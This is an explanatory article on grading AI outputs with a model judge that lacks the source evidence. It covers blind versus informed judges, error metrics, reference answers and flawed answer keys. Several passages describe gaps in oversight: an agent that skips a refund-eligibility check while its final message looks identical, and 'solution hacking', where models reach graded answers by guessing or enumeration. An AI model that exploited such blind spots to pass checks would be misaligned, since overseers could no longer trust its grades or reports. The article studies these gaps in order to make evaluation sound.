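# Grading AI outputs when the judge cannot see what the model saw

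## What the judge sees and what it lacks

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce far more output than people can read, so developers use a second model to grade it, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge ranks systems on leaderboards, helps developers decide which ones to release, and sends work back for revision. It often grades without seeing the material the first model worked from, such as a photograph, a contract, search results, or the log of an agent's actions. How much to trust its grade depends on what that material contained and what the judge received instead.

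*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 answers from retrieval-augmented systems, which search for relevant passages and then write an answer from them. Human annotators marked the errors in these answers at the word level. One user had asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. The annotators marked this reply as contradicting the passages.

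In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a judging model only the reply and asked whether it contained an error. The model found none in any of three runs. When they also supplied the three passages, the same model flagged the reply and pointed to the first passage's price range of $100 to $300 per square foot, potentially as much as $400 to $500.

The judge's earlier verdicts are understandable. The reply is fluent, and a careful assistant should decline to guess when information is missing. If the passages had contained no prices, the same reply would have been correct. A judge that reads only the reply cannot tell whether the passages contained prices, so it must give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

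### The vocabulary

The judge is the person or model that decides whether an output is acceptable. The evidence is the material the output had to respect, which here is the three passages but elsewhere may be an image, a long document, the results of tool calls or a set of instructions. The judge's view is everything it receives about one case. Kumar and colleagues call a judge "blind" when it lacks the evidence and the same judge "informed" when it has the evidence. The judge and its prompt must stay the same so that any change in its verdicts can be attributed to the evidence.

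A team that cannot show the judge the passages can supply a stand-in for them. It might write a reference answer, prepared in advance, that the judge treats as correct, such as "roughly $100 to $300 per square foot, and up to $500 in some cases". Or it might write a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met, with an entry such as "gives a price per square foot". Descriptions of an image and quotations from a document can serve the same purpose.

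Either the reference answer or the rubric would have exposed the error about the second floor, because each contains the fact that the judge lacked. Neither would help the judge catch a reply that got the price right but misreported what the passages said about building permits, unless its writer had thought to include permits.

### Missing evidence and missing ability

A judge can fail even when it has all the evidence, as well as when some is missing. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk that allows a clean comparison of the two cases. An agent (a program that acts by calling tools) looks up orders, checks whether customers are eligible for refunds and issues them. Mohammadi took correct runs and inserted a single fault into each. In one type of fault, the agent refunds the right amount but skips the eligibility check, and its final message to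 the customer is identical to the one in the correct run. A judge that reads only the customer's request and this message cannot catch the skipped check, however capable it is. The evidence gap is the difference between what the model saw and what the judge sees.

Mohammadi also gave two small open models the full record of every run, with the same instruction to check each step. The larger model (14 billion parameters) flagged every skipped check and none of the 100 correct runs. The smaller one (8 billion) flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 correct ones, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. The larger model's results show that the record contained what a judge needed, so the smaller model's failure reflects an ability gap, at least under Mohammadi's prompt.

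A stronger model may close an ability gap, but closing an evidence gap requires the evidence itself or a substitute that contains the relevant part. Someone who sees a grader fail and buys a more expensive model is assuming that the grader lacked ability. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one did not make up for a missing source. General knowledge helps a little. A capable judge can probably estimate roughly what a second floor costs, but it cannot determine whether these three passages gave a figure, which was the point at issue.

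Published studies of judging examine different gaps between the judge and the model being judged. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) separates "capability asymmetric" set-ups, in which the judge is a weaker model, from "information asymmetric" ones, in which the judge may be the same model but cannot read the text it needs. This difference shows up in findings about debate, where two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat a judge answering alone on reading tasks where the judge lacked the text, but got mixed results on tasks where the judge was not missing any text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) deliberately studies a capability gap, with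 Claude Opus 4.5 arguing before weaker models and human non-experts, so its results should not be applied to a competent judge that lacks only the source text.

### Why judges go without the evidence

The plainest reason for not showing the judge the source is cost. Vendors charge by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. Kumar and colleagues give list prices per million input tokens of $0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.8, so a judge that reads a million-token source costs between 30 cents and $5 per answer, before any charge for its output. *WildTrace* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long reports and novels, used three judges to grade 18 systems on 481 questions, which comes to roughly 26,000 verdicts. Kumar and colleagues dropped one judge after 30 of 400 items because its projected cost exceeded their budget.

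Some evidence is too long to fit in the judge's context window. One novel in WildTrace runs to about 950,000 tokens, which exceeds the input limit of one of the tested models, and a judge built on that model would have the same limit. A source that does fit may still be too long for the judge to use well, in which case the judge has the evidence but lacks the ability to grade with it.

Format and privacy can also keep evidence from the judge. A judge that reads only text cannot take in a photograph or a recording, so someone has to describe it in words first. Tool results in customer support include names and orders, and a hospital's assistant reads patient files. An operator may have the right to process such records on its own systems but not to send them to another company's model or to outside graders, though it may still be free to send a rubric.

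Another reason to withhold the evidence, which would apply even if it were short, cheap and public, is that the judge might trust its own reading of it over a better one. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) test models on 522 image and video questions that people find easy. Their judge does not see the media. It checks each answer against a rubric and a human-written reference answer, which they say keeps it from "re-adjudicating perception". Their results support this choice. The judge, Claude Opus 5, got 30.5% right when it answered the questions itself, against 93.1% for people. If it could see the media, it might well misread them and overrule a correct reference answer. The drawback is that the judge inherits any mistake in the reference answer.

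In clinical trials, the clinicians who assess patients often do not know which treatment each patient received, because their expectations could bias the assessment. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, looked for the same effect in model judges. They had a model answer a question, showed it the supposed views of six other people and let it answer again. Judges then rated the final answer twice, once with the six views shown and once without. Seeing the views raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'.

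The argument for hiding material from a judge applies only when a correct output did not have to be consistent with that material. A good answer did not have to agree with the six views, so they were not evidence, and hiding them protects the grade. Hiding the retrieved passages from the judge of the second-floor reply protected nothing, because a correct reply had to be consistent with them.

Often, I suspect, nobody decided at all.

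Kumar and colleagues point out that standard judge prompts have a place for the user's request and the answer, and sometimes for a rubric or a reference answer. Checks built for retrieval systems add the retrieved passages. The standard prompts have no place for the operator's instructions or the tools the system called, so a team that adopts one withholds both from the judge by default. Guerra and colleagues add that published evaluations rarely report what the judge saw.

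### Four common set-ups

| Set-up | What the model sees | What the judge sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an image | Image or video clip, question | Question, reference answer, rubric, the model's answer | Guo and colleagues |
| Tool-using agent | Request, every tool call and its result | Request, final reply | The reply-only judge in Mohammadi |
| Long document | Whole document, question | Question, rubric, the model's answer | Chen and colleagues |
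| Debate | Source text, question (both debaters) | Question, the debaters' arguments | Khan and colleagues |

The set-ups differ in who wrote the material that the judge sees in place of the evidence. For the image questions and the long documents, the benchmark's builders wrote it before any model answered, and they could see the evidence. A judge that sees only an agent's reply has just the agent's own account of its work. A debate judge also depends on interested parties, but each debater has an opponent who can see the same text and has a motive to object.

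### Measuring a judge

Suppose a team has 200 answers, and people who have read the evidence find 20 of them faulty and 180 sound. A judge then goes through the same answers and flags 15 of the faulty ones and 27 of the sound ones. (The counts are invented.)

Recall is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, here 27 out of 180, or 0.15. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of sound outputs that the judge does not flag, here (0.75 + 0.85) / 2, or 0.80. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is inadequate, as a comparison of this judge with two worthless ones shows.

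| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One that flags nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One that flags everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Because faults are rare here, the judge that never flags anything has the best plain accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.5, the level of chance, as is that of a judge that flags everything. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a real choice between two judges on 1,000 samples, 8.3% of which contained violations. Plain accuracy favoured the judge that caught 57% of the violations, while balanced accuracy favoured the one that caught 76%.

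Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the proportion of faulty answers. In the example it is 15 out of 42, or 36%. If half of the 200 answers were faulty and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would be 83%. Precision matters to whoever reviews the flags, but it is a poor basis for comparing judges tested on different sets of answers.

Collot and colleagues also show what a judge's errors do to a comparison between two models. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false alarm rate and *x* for the true share of faulty outputs. The share that the judge flags is then

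*y* = *r x* + *f* (1 − *x*).

With the invented figures, a model that is faulty 10% of the time appears faulty 21% of the time, and one that is faulty 20% of the time appears faulty 27% of the time, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6. The shrinkage factor is *r* − *f*, here 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the same quantity on another scale, (1 + *r* − *f*) / 2. When balanced accuracy is 0.5, the factor is zero, and the judge cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one however many outputs it grades.

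Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which may not suit a team for whom a missed fault is much worse than an unnecessary review. Such a team should look at recall and the false alarm rate separately, and at which faults the judge missed. If all five missed answers in the example contradicted a source that the judge never saw, and no other answers in the set did, then the judge caught every fault except those of this kind, which the overall recall of 0.75 does not show.

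## Working out which errors the judge cannot detect

The team in that example learned what its judge missed only because people had checked 200 answers against the evidence. The team could have worked out much of this beforehand from a list of what the judge receives.

An evaluator can find the errors a judge cannot detect by listing the facts that would make an acceptable output unacceptable, then checking whether each one changes anything in the judge's view. The table shows this for an invented refund desk like the one Mohammadi simulated, using three views that each add to the one before.

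| What went wrong | Request and final reply | Plus the tool calls | Plus the tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply ignores the customer's question | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| The agent skipped the eligibility check | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| The check came back negative and the agent paid anyway | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| The refund exceeds what the customer paid | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
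| The operator's rules required a manager's approval | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The last row stays hidden even from a judge with the full record of the run, because the rule sits in the operator's instructions.

In the excessive refund case, suppose the agent refunds $60 on a $40 order and reports the amount truthfully. The fault changes the amount in the reply, but the judge still cannot detect it, because a correct refund on a $60 order would produce the same reply. So the test for each fact is whether some acceptable case would give the judge exactly the same view.

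The list also shows what a team can safely leave out. Kumar and colleagues consider a condensed version of the evidence adequate if it merges two situations only when every possible output would deserve the same verdict in both. For the question about the second floor, the condensed version must show whether the three passages contain a price, but it can omit who wrote them and the order in which they arrived.

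### Why identical views force an error

The argument that applied to the second-floor reply works for any judge and any evidence:

1. The judge's verdict depends on its view and on things that stay the same from case to case, such as its training and its prompt.
2. Suppose a sound case and a faulty case produce the same view.
3. The judge then gives both the same verdict.
4. If it accepts both, it misses a fault. If it flags both, it raises a false alarm.

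Models often sample their answers at random, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same view, but this does not reduce the expected number of errors. If the judge flags the shared view with probability *p*, it misses the fault with probability 1 − *p* and raises a false alarm with probability *p*, so it makes one expected error per pair whatever *p* is.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves the general result that if an observer cannot tell two cases apart, anything it computes from what it perceives is the same for both. This applies to the judge's stated confidence as well as its verdict, so asking the judge how sure it is will not reveal which case is faulty.

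Some common remedies fail for the same reason. Taking several votes from one judge can reduce random errors, but every vote is based on the same view. A second judge that draws the same distinctions has the same limitation. Mahran also gives an example that applies to rubrics, in which worked solutions have either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer that is a digit from 0 to 9, making twenty kinds of solution. A judge whose rubric covers only the final answer can distinguish ten, and adding more detail about final answers doesn't raise that number. A second judge that reads only the reasoning can distinguish just two, but together the judges can distinguish all twenty.

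### The lowest error a view allows

Real views are seldom perfectly ambiguous. Most outputs that look a certain way may be sound and a few faulty, in which case the best a judge can do is accept them all and be wrong about the few. If *v* stands for a view, the lowest error rate that any judge can reach is

minimum error = Σ *P*(*v*) × min{ *P*(sound | *v*), *P*(faulty | *v*) },

where the sum runs over all the views. Statisticians call this the Bayes error, and Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, credit the formula to Cover (1968).

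As an invented example, suppose a retrieval assistant's replies come in two kinds that the judge can distinguish. Replies that give a figure make up 70% of cases, and 10% of them are faulty. Replies that say the passages do not contain the answer make up the other 30%, and 60% of those are faulty. Out of 1,000 cases:

| View | Cases | Faulty | Sound | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
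| Gives a figure | 700 | 70 | 630 | Accept | 70 missed faults |
| Says the answer is not there | 300 | 180 | 120 | Flag | 120 false alarms |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | | 190 |

The best possible judge is wrong on 19% of cases. It catches 180 of the 250 faults (72%) and rejects 120 of the 750 sound replies (16%). Its balanced accuracy is 0.78, so no judge with this view can reach 0.9.

The same arithmetic gives the value of an additional piece of evidence. Suppose the judge also learned whether any retrieved passage contains a currency symbol, and that this split the 300 refusals into 150 that are 90% faulty and 150 that are 30% faulty. The judge would flag the first group and accept the second, making 15 + 45 = 60 errors instead of 120. If the split were instead into 100 cases that are 70% faulty and 200 that are 55% faulty, the judge would still flag both groups and make 120 errors. Information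 that changes no verdict does not reduce the number of errors, however relevant it looks. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on automatic repair of the software around AI agents, proves the same minimum for telling two causes of a failure apart. This minimum holds for randomised rules too, and a further check can lower it only if the result separates the causes better than the existing evidence does.

The minimum error has the same weakness as plain accuracy. If only 40% of the refusals were faulty, accepting everything would give the fewest errors, 190 in 1,000, and catch no faults. Flagging the refusals would give 250 errors but catch 63% of the faults, for a balanced accuracy of 0.70. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) derives the corresponding limit for balanced accuracy. A judge reaches it by flagging any view with a higher share of faulty cases than the whole set, even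 if most cases with that view are sound.

The formula is harder to apply to real data because free-text replies rarely repeat word for word. A team can sort replies into rough kinds, as in the example, and have people with the evidence check a sample of each. The estimated minimum will then tend to be too high, since a judge that reads the whole reply can draw finer distinctions than the sorting did. Treating every reply as its own view makes the estimate too low. With only one label per reply, each view appears to be either always sound or always faulty, so the estimated minimum is zero. I would use the rough figure to decide whether the judge needs more evidence, not as a target.

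### What a cleverer judge can and cannot do

A strong judge's general knowledge may lead it to suspect an error even when it cannot see the retrieved passages. For example, passages retrieved for a question about building costs usually contain prices, so the judge may flag a reply that says it found none.

The formula already includes this advantage. The best judge flags such refusals because it knows that 60% of them are faulty. A weaker judge that does not know this, or that overlooks clues in the wording, will do worse than the minimum. But even the best judge will also flag the refusals whose passages really had no prices, because what it learned in training is the same in both cases. A judge that can search the web differs only in that its view includes the search results, which help to the extent that they recover the passages the assistant had.

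A judge's background knowledge can also make its grades less accurate. HaluEval is a dataset that pairs correct answers with invented ones. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge answers from its question-answering part without the questions or the supporting text, and the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.790. When they added the questions, it fell to 0.645, and the share of correct answers that the judge flagged rose from 20% to 54%. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and grade against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative.

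The 0.790 is also somewhat suspect. A judge that does not know the question must rely mostly on how the answer reads, so HaluEval's invented answers presumably read differently from its correct ones. A deployed system's errors may not be distinguishable in this way.

### How much the evidence is worth in practice

The argument shows that a blind judge has a limit but not how far below an informed judge it will fall. Kumar and colleagues measured the difference on public datasets in which the correct verdicts were already known. They kept the judge's prompt identical to the byte except for the block containing the source. The blind judge still received a rubric naming the kinds of error to look for, so it was a fairly strong version of a judge without evidence. (They also ran experiments on reference answers, on shortened sources and on systems that revise their work after reading the judge's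 reports.)

The cleanest results come from datasets where scoring doesn't require interpreting what the judge wrote. One is LLM-AggreFact, which contains claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The study took 100 claims from each of its eleven parts, half with each label. The judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the claim and 0.775 to 0.795 when they also saw the document.

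On RAGTruth, the judges had to quote the faulty text. The dataset's scoring method compares the characters they quoted with those the annotators marked and gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The test used 250 answers with errors and 50 without.

| Judge | F1, blind | F1, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
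| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The strongest judge without the passages did worse than the weakest judge with them. F1 varied by 0.03 across models when judges lacked the passages and by 0.14 when they had them. Similar scores from three commercial models without the passages do not establish a ceiling, though, and Kumar and colleagues call the pattern a plateau rather than a bound.

### When blindness shows up as false alarms

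The identical-views argument implies that a judge without evidence will make an error, but not which kind. A judge that trusts fluent text will miss faults, and one that suspects anything it cannot confirm will raise false alarms. The error with the second-floor reply was a missed fault.

On FRANK, a dataset of news summaries with a label for each sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged too many correct sentences when it could not see the article. It flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but recall alone is misleading here because it also flagged 80% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.565. With the article, balanced accuracy rose to 0.769. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell to 31%, since recall also dropped, to 84%.

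### When the source helps little or does harm

More evidence can never raise the lowest error a judge could achieve, since an ideal judge could ignore anything unhelpful, but actual judges are not ideal. Adding the supporting knowledge raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on its summaries of long documents, and neither gain is clearly distinguishable from zero. For the summaries, Kumar and colleagues conclude that the judge had the source but could not use it at that length, an ability gap like the one Mohammadi's smaller model showed.

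When the judge checked translations from English, adding the original text lowered the share of marked errors it found by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. The study's explanation is that the original drew the judge's attention to whether the meaning carried over, in a language it reads less well. This is plausible, since a reader can spot clumsy German without seeing the English, but nobody tested it.

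These exceptions fit the procedure at the start of the section. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error from four datasets by where the proof of the error lies. Adding the source lowered recall by 0.10 on average when the proof was entirely in the output, and raised it by 0.21 when the proof was entirely outside. Across all the categories, the rank correlation between the location of the proof and the change in recall was 0.65, or 0.58 without the two translation pairs. Someone who had read only the definitions of the error types could therefore have predicted roughly where the source would help.

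### How far to trust these measurements

The study's three authors all work at one company, Hosho, and they report some weaknesses in the design themselves. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81 of them. Fifty went in the predicted direction, and 32 met the numerical threshold they had set. The predictions that held up were mostly simple contrasts, such as informed judges beating blind ones, while attempts to predict the size of an effect from information theory mostly failed. They kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot verify that the predictions came before the runs.

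One prominent result, that seeing the source helps the judge find errors, depends on how the study matched the judge's complaints to the annotators' marks. On 562 marked errors in RAGTruth, seeing the source raised recall from 65% to 91% under a lenient method, in which a small model decided whether a complaint identified the error. Under a strict method based on overlapping quotations, recall was 95% for the blind judge, which did not see the source, and 92% for the informed judge, which did. The strict method overstates the blind judge's recall because that judge quotes so much of each answer that it is bound to cover the errors, even if its complaint is about something else. No person has read the lenient method's decisions. A second model repeated a sample of them and agreed on 92% of the blind judge's complaints and 96% of the informed judge's, which is reassuring but does not replace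 human review.

The FRANK figures also rely on the lenient method, though an earlier run with the strict method gave a similar contrast (0.59 versus 0.79). The LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth F1 results don't depend on either method, so the case for showing the judge its evidence should rest on them.

### A legal version of the same test

Auditors face this problem when they reconstruct what an AI agent did from its logs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes an "evidentiary-adequacy criterion" for yes-or-no findings about specific events. Under this criterion, a record is adequate for a finding only if its contents determine the answer. For the findings Janssen considers, the record must include a typing, which assigns each event to the relevant legal category, and the relation between events on which the finding depends.

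Suppose one agent in a bank is allowed to read confidential files about a merger, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The log shows that the first agent read the files, that the second sent a message, and that both had permission. The legal question is whether anything from the files reached the desk. A judge can answer it from the log only if the log marks the files as confidential and the desk as barred from receiving their contents, and traces the message back to the information that went into it. Otherwise, the log would look the same whether or not the information leaked. Making the log tamper-proof would not help, because that shows only that nobody altered it afterwards.

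Janssen applies the same reasoning to three other questions: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a person could have intervened, and whether an agent's delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. An ordinary log, for example, records that an action ran and when, but not whether anyone had both the authority and the time to stop it.

The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. A record may have the right structure and still be incomplete or false, or a reviewer may misread it. The criterion also covers only findings about particular events, not questions such as whether a system is fair or robust.

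I think it is fair to object that the logic here is trivial. If the answer depends on a fact that the record leaves open, the record leaves the answer open too. The same objection applies to the identical-views argument, which takes four lines. The harder task is finding out which facts a given record leaves open, and standard judge prompts that leave out the operator's instructions suggest that people often skip it. Janssen raises another form of the objection, that the criterion would add nothing if the records organisations already keep contained the typing and the relations.

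Janssen has designed an experiment that could settle that but reports no results. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions. The first would use a bare log, the second a log that also shows where information came from, and the third a record with both the relations and the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on relations, the criterion would be false or trivial for that setting.

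The experts may also answer "cannot determine from this record", and it is worth giving a model judge the same option. In the identical-views argument, the judge is bound to make errors only because it must either accept or flag each reply. In the example with 1,000 replies, a judge that sent all 300 refusals to reviewers who could read the passages would leave 70 errors instead of 190, assuming the reviewers made none. It would have to send all 300 because it cannot tell from what it sees which 120 are sound.

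## Grading against a reference answer

Sending answers to people who can read the evidence means paying someone to read it again each time. A team can instead have one person read it once and write a reference answer. The judge then receives the question, the reference and a candidate answer, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. Because it only compares answers, it needs neither the evidence nor the ability to answer the question. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models given a reference could accurately judge answers even to questions they had got wrong themselves. Guo and colleagues grade their image questions this way, and developers use the same comparison to reward reasoning models during training.

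A judge needs rules for deciding whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructed its human graders that if the reference is "December 20", the answer "December" is wrong because it is underspecified, while "December 20, in Paris" is right as long as the extra information is not incorrect. A judge without such rules applies its own, which may be stricter than people's. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, gave its judge the official answers and compared its verdicts on GPT-4o's replies with those of human raters. The judge agreed with the raters on 88.3% of replies, but it rejected 15% of the replies they accepted and accepted only 3% of the replies they rejected. Some of the replies the judge rejected were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

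Comparing an answer with a reference also takes some ability. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half of them correct, and gives judges the reference for each. The best judge was right on 96% and a small one, Llama-3.1-8B, on 73%. A program that compares answers by fixed rules was right on 67%. It did well on numerical answers but was close to chance on multiple-choice and free-text ones. On 1,000 harder cases, chosen because five strong models had split three to two, the best judges were right on 88%.

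### One acceptable answer or many

Kumar and colleagues tested references on two kinds of task and got opposite results. The tasks were FRANK's news summaries, for which a person wrote the reference summary, and HaluEval's questions, each of which has one correct answer. The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy.

| Shown with the output | FRANK summaries | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
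| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

On the summaries, the judge did no better with the reference alone than with neither the reference nor the article. Adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit because the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences instead of 31%, although it also caught more of the faulty ones (93% instead of 84%).

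A reference summary is a poor substitute for the full article because it leaves out accurate details. Suppose an article reports that a council has approved a bridge, that it will cost £40 million and that work starts in March. The reference summary mentions only the approval and the cost. A candidate sentence that says work starts in March is correct and one that says May is wrong, but a judge that flags anything missing from the reference will flag both.

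This explains why the reference fails on its own, but not why a judge that also has the article would still flag the March sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts of the same kind is easier than searching an article for the relevant passage, so the judge mostly makes the easier comparison. They label this an interpretation of their measurements, in which the false alarm rate with both texts (70%) was closer to the rate with the reference alone (85%) than to the rate with the article alone. It would be worth testing whether the harm disappears when the prompt says that the reference is one acceptable summary among many.

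On HaluEval, the table overstates the reference's advantage over the source. Correct answers there repeat the reference, so the judge could recognise them easily and flagged only 4% of them. Recall on the invented answers is a fairer comparison, and it was 88% with the reference and 85% with the source.

Repeat runs of both experiments gave nearly the same figures, but both experiments used only one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the HaluEval run was exploratory. The contrast still makes sense, because a reference that gives the only acceptable answer contains everything the judge needs, while a single reference summary leaves out most of what other correct summaries might include.

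RevisEval, a method proposed by Zhang, Wang and colleagues for open-ended tasks, adapts the reference to each response. A model revises the response, and the judge uses the revised version as the reference. This should keep the judge from penalizing harmless differences in which details a response includes. But if the revising model has not read the article either, it cannot know whether to change May to March.

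### Right answers that may not deserve a pass

Even where only one answer is correct, matching it may not be enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of primes until a product matched. A judge with the answer key gives it full marks. Ren, Zhai and colleagues call the model's approach "solution hacking", which means reaching the correct answer by search, guessing or enumeration at the step the problem was meant to test.

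Whether that is a fault depends on what the grade is for. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so matching the reference proves this answer right, which is enough for someone who only wants the primes. But the grade misleads anyone who takes it as evidence that the model can do the intended number theory. Guessing is harder to defend, as when another model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing and checking a candidate.

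Ren and colleagues built a detector from a panel of models. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions. They treat these rates as lower bounds because the detector caught only 61% of the solutions that experts labelled as hacked. But their figures also imply that it flagged about 17% of the solutions that experts called clean, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The rise with difficulty is more believable than any one percentage. To catch such cases, the judge needs to see the model's working and have a criterion about method.

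A judge can also miss invented detail that accompanies a right answer. Under the grading rule above, "December 20, in Paris" passes only if Paris is correct, but a judge whose reference is "December 20" cannot check that. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) estimated how often an answer that matches the reference contains a factual error. They used EVOUNA, which labels answers from five question-answering systems by whether they agree with reference answers. Annotators who looked up the facts themselves found that about 4% of the answers labelled correct were wrong. The questions were short and factual. The rate is probably higher for longer answers, which have more room for claims that no reference covers.

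### Correct answers that the reference omits

The opposite error was much more common in the same data. About 30% of the answers that EVOUNA labels incorrect were factually correct. Some references were incomplete and others were out of date. For instance, if the question is which actor won an Oscar for playing the Joker and the reference is Heath Ledger, a judge that follows the reference will reject Joaquin Phoenix, who also won for the role.

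A language model recognises paraphrases better than string matching does, but it can still mark down a correct answer that its reference leaves out. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that annotators had found correct but reference-based labels had marked wrong. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

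Their own grader, FactForm, normally accepts an answer that matches the reference, but lowers the score if the answer also contains a false statement about the thing asked. If the answer does not match, FactForm consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia. A model searches for that material using only the question, so a wrong answer cannot steer the search towards passages that seem to support it. The judge relies on its own knowledge only if the note does not settle whether the differing answer is correct.

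On fresh EVOUNA answers, FactForm took an average of 0.08 off the scores of correct answers, compared with 0.20 for a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts from the references alone. It also gave wrong answers more credit, an average of 0.07 compared with 0.03, so a team that mainly fears accepting errors might prefer the simpler judge. FactForm also depends on public facts. Wikipedia doesn't contain the terms of a customer's contract, so for private material the grader would have to search the evidence itself.

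### Errors in the answer key

If the reference answer to the second-floor question had mistakenly been "$10 to $30 per square foot", the judge would reject every correct reply and accept any that repeated the mistake. Such errors are common enough to matter even in prominent benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for its public questions. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. Disagreement does not prove that the reference answer is wrong, but it limits how much we can conclude from a difference of a few points between models.

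In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts, with help from models, approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid. They looked for problems that included ambiguous questions, missing conditions and flawed explanations as well as incorrect, incomplete or vague answers, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

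That gain suggests that the old key had been marking correct answers wrong. Some caution is due, because the reviewers used models' attempts to find suspect questions and propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but this process may be better at finding errors in the key when the models gave a different answer than when they gave the same wrong one.

A reference can also favour one of the systems under comparison. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) studied a benchmark for finding personal information in text in six languages. When they replaced the published reference with one from an independent expert review, the margin between two fixed outputs changed by 2.95 percentage points. The published reference was partly a copy of one of these outputs, because an undocumented default had usually kept one annotator's labels when the original annotators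 disagreed and nobody adjudicated.

### Judges that overrule the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference they believe to be false. For each question, drawn from four datasets, they made a wrong reference by changing the correct one. In one case, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They then wrote one candidate answer to match each reference and asked the judge to grade all four combinations of reference and candidate. A judge that follows its instructions accepts a candidate whenever it matches the reference supplied. Half the pairs match, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

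These results are for SciQ, a set of science questions, with wrong references drawn at random from other questions. The drops were largest on this dataset.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

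The judges most often failed by rejecting a candidate that plainly matched the wrong reference. To find out why, Lee and colleagues picked questions that the judge answered differently from the original key, and used the judge's own answer as the replacement reference. The drop almost disappeared, so the judges could compare a candidate with a reference, but they failed when the result conflicted with their own answers. Detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

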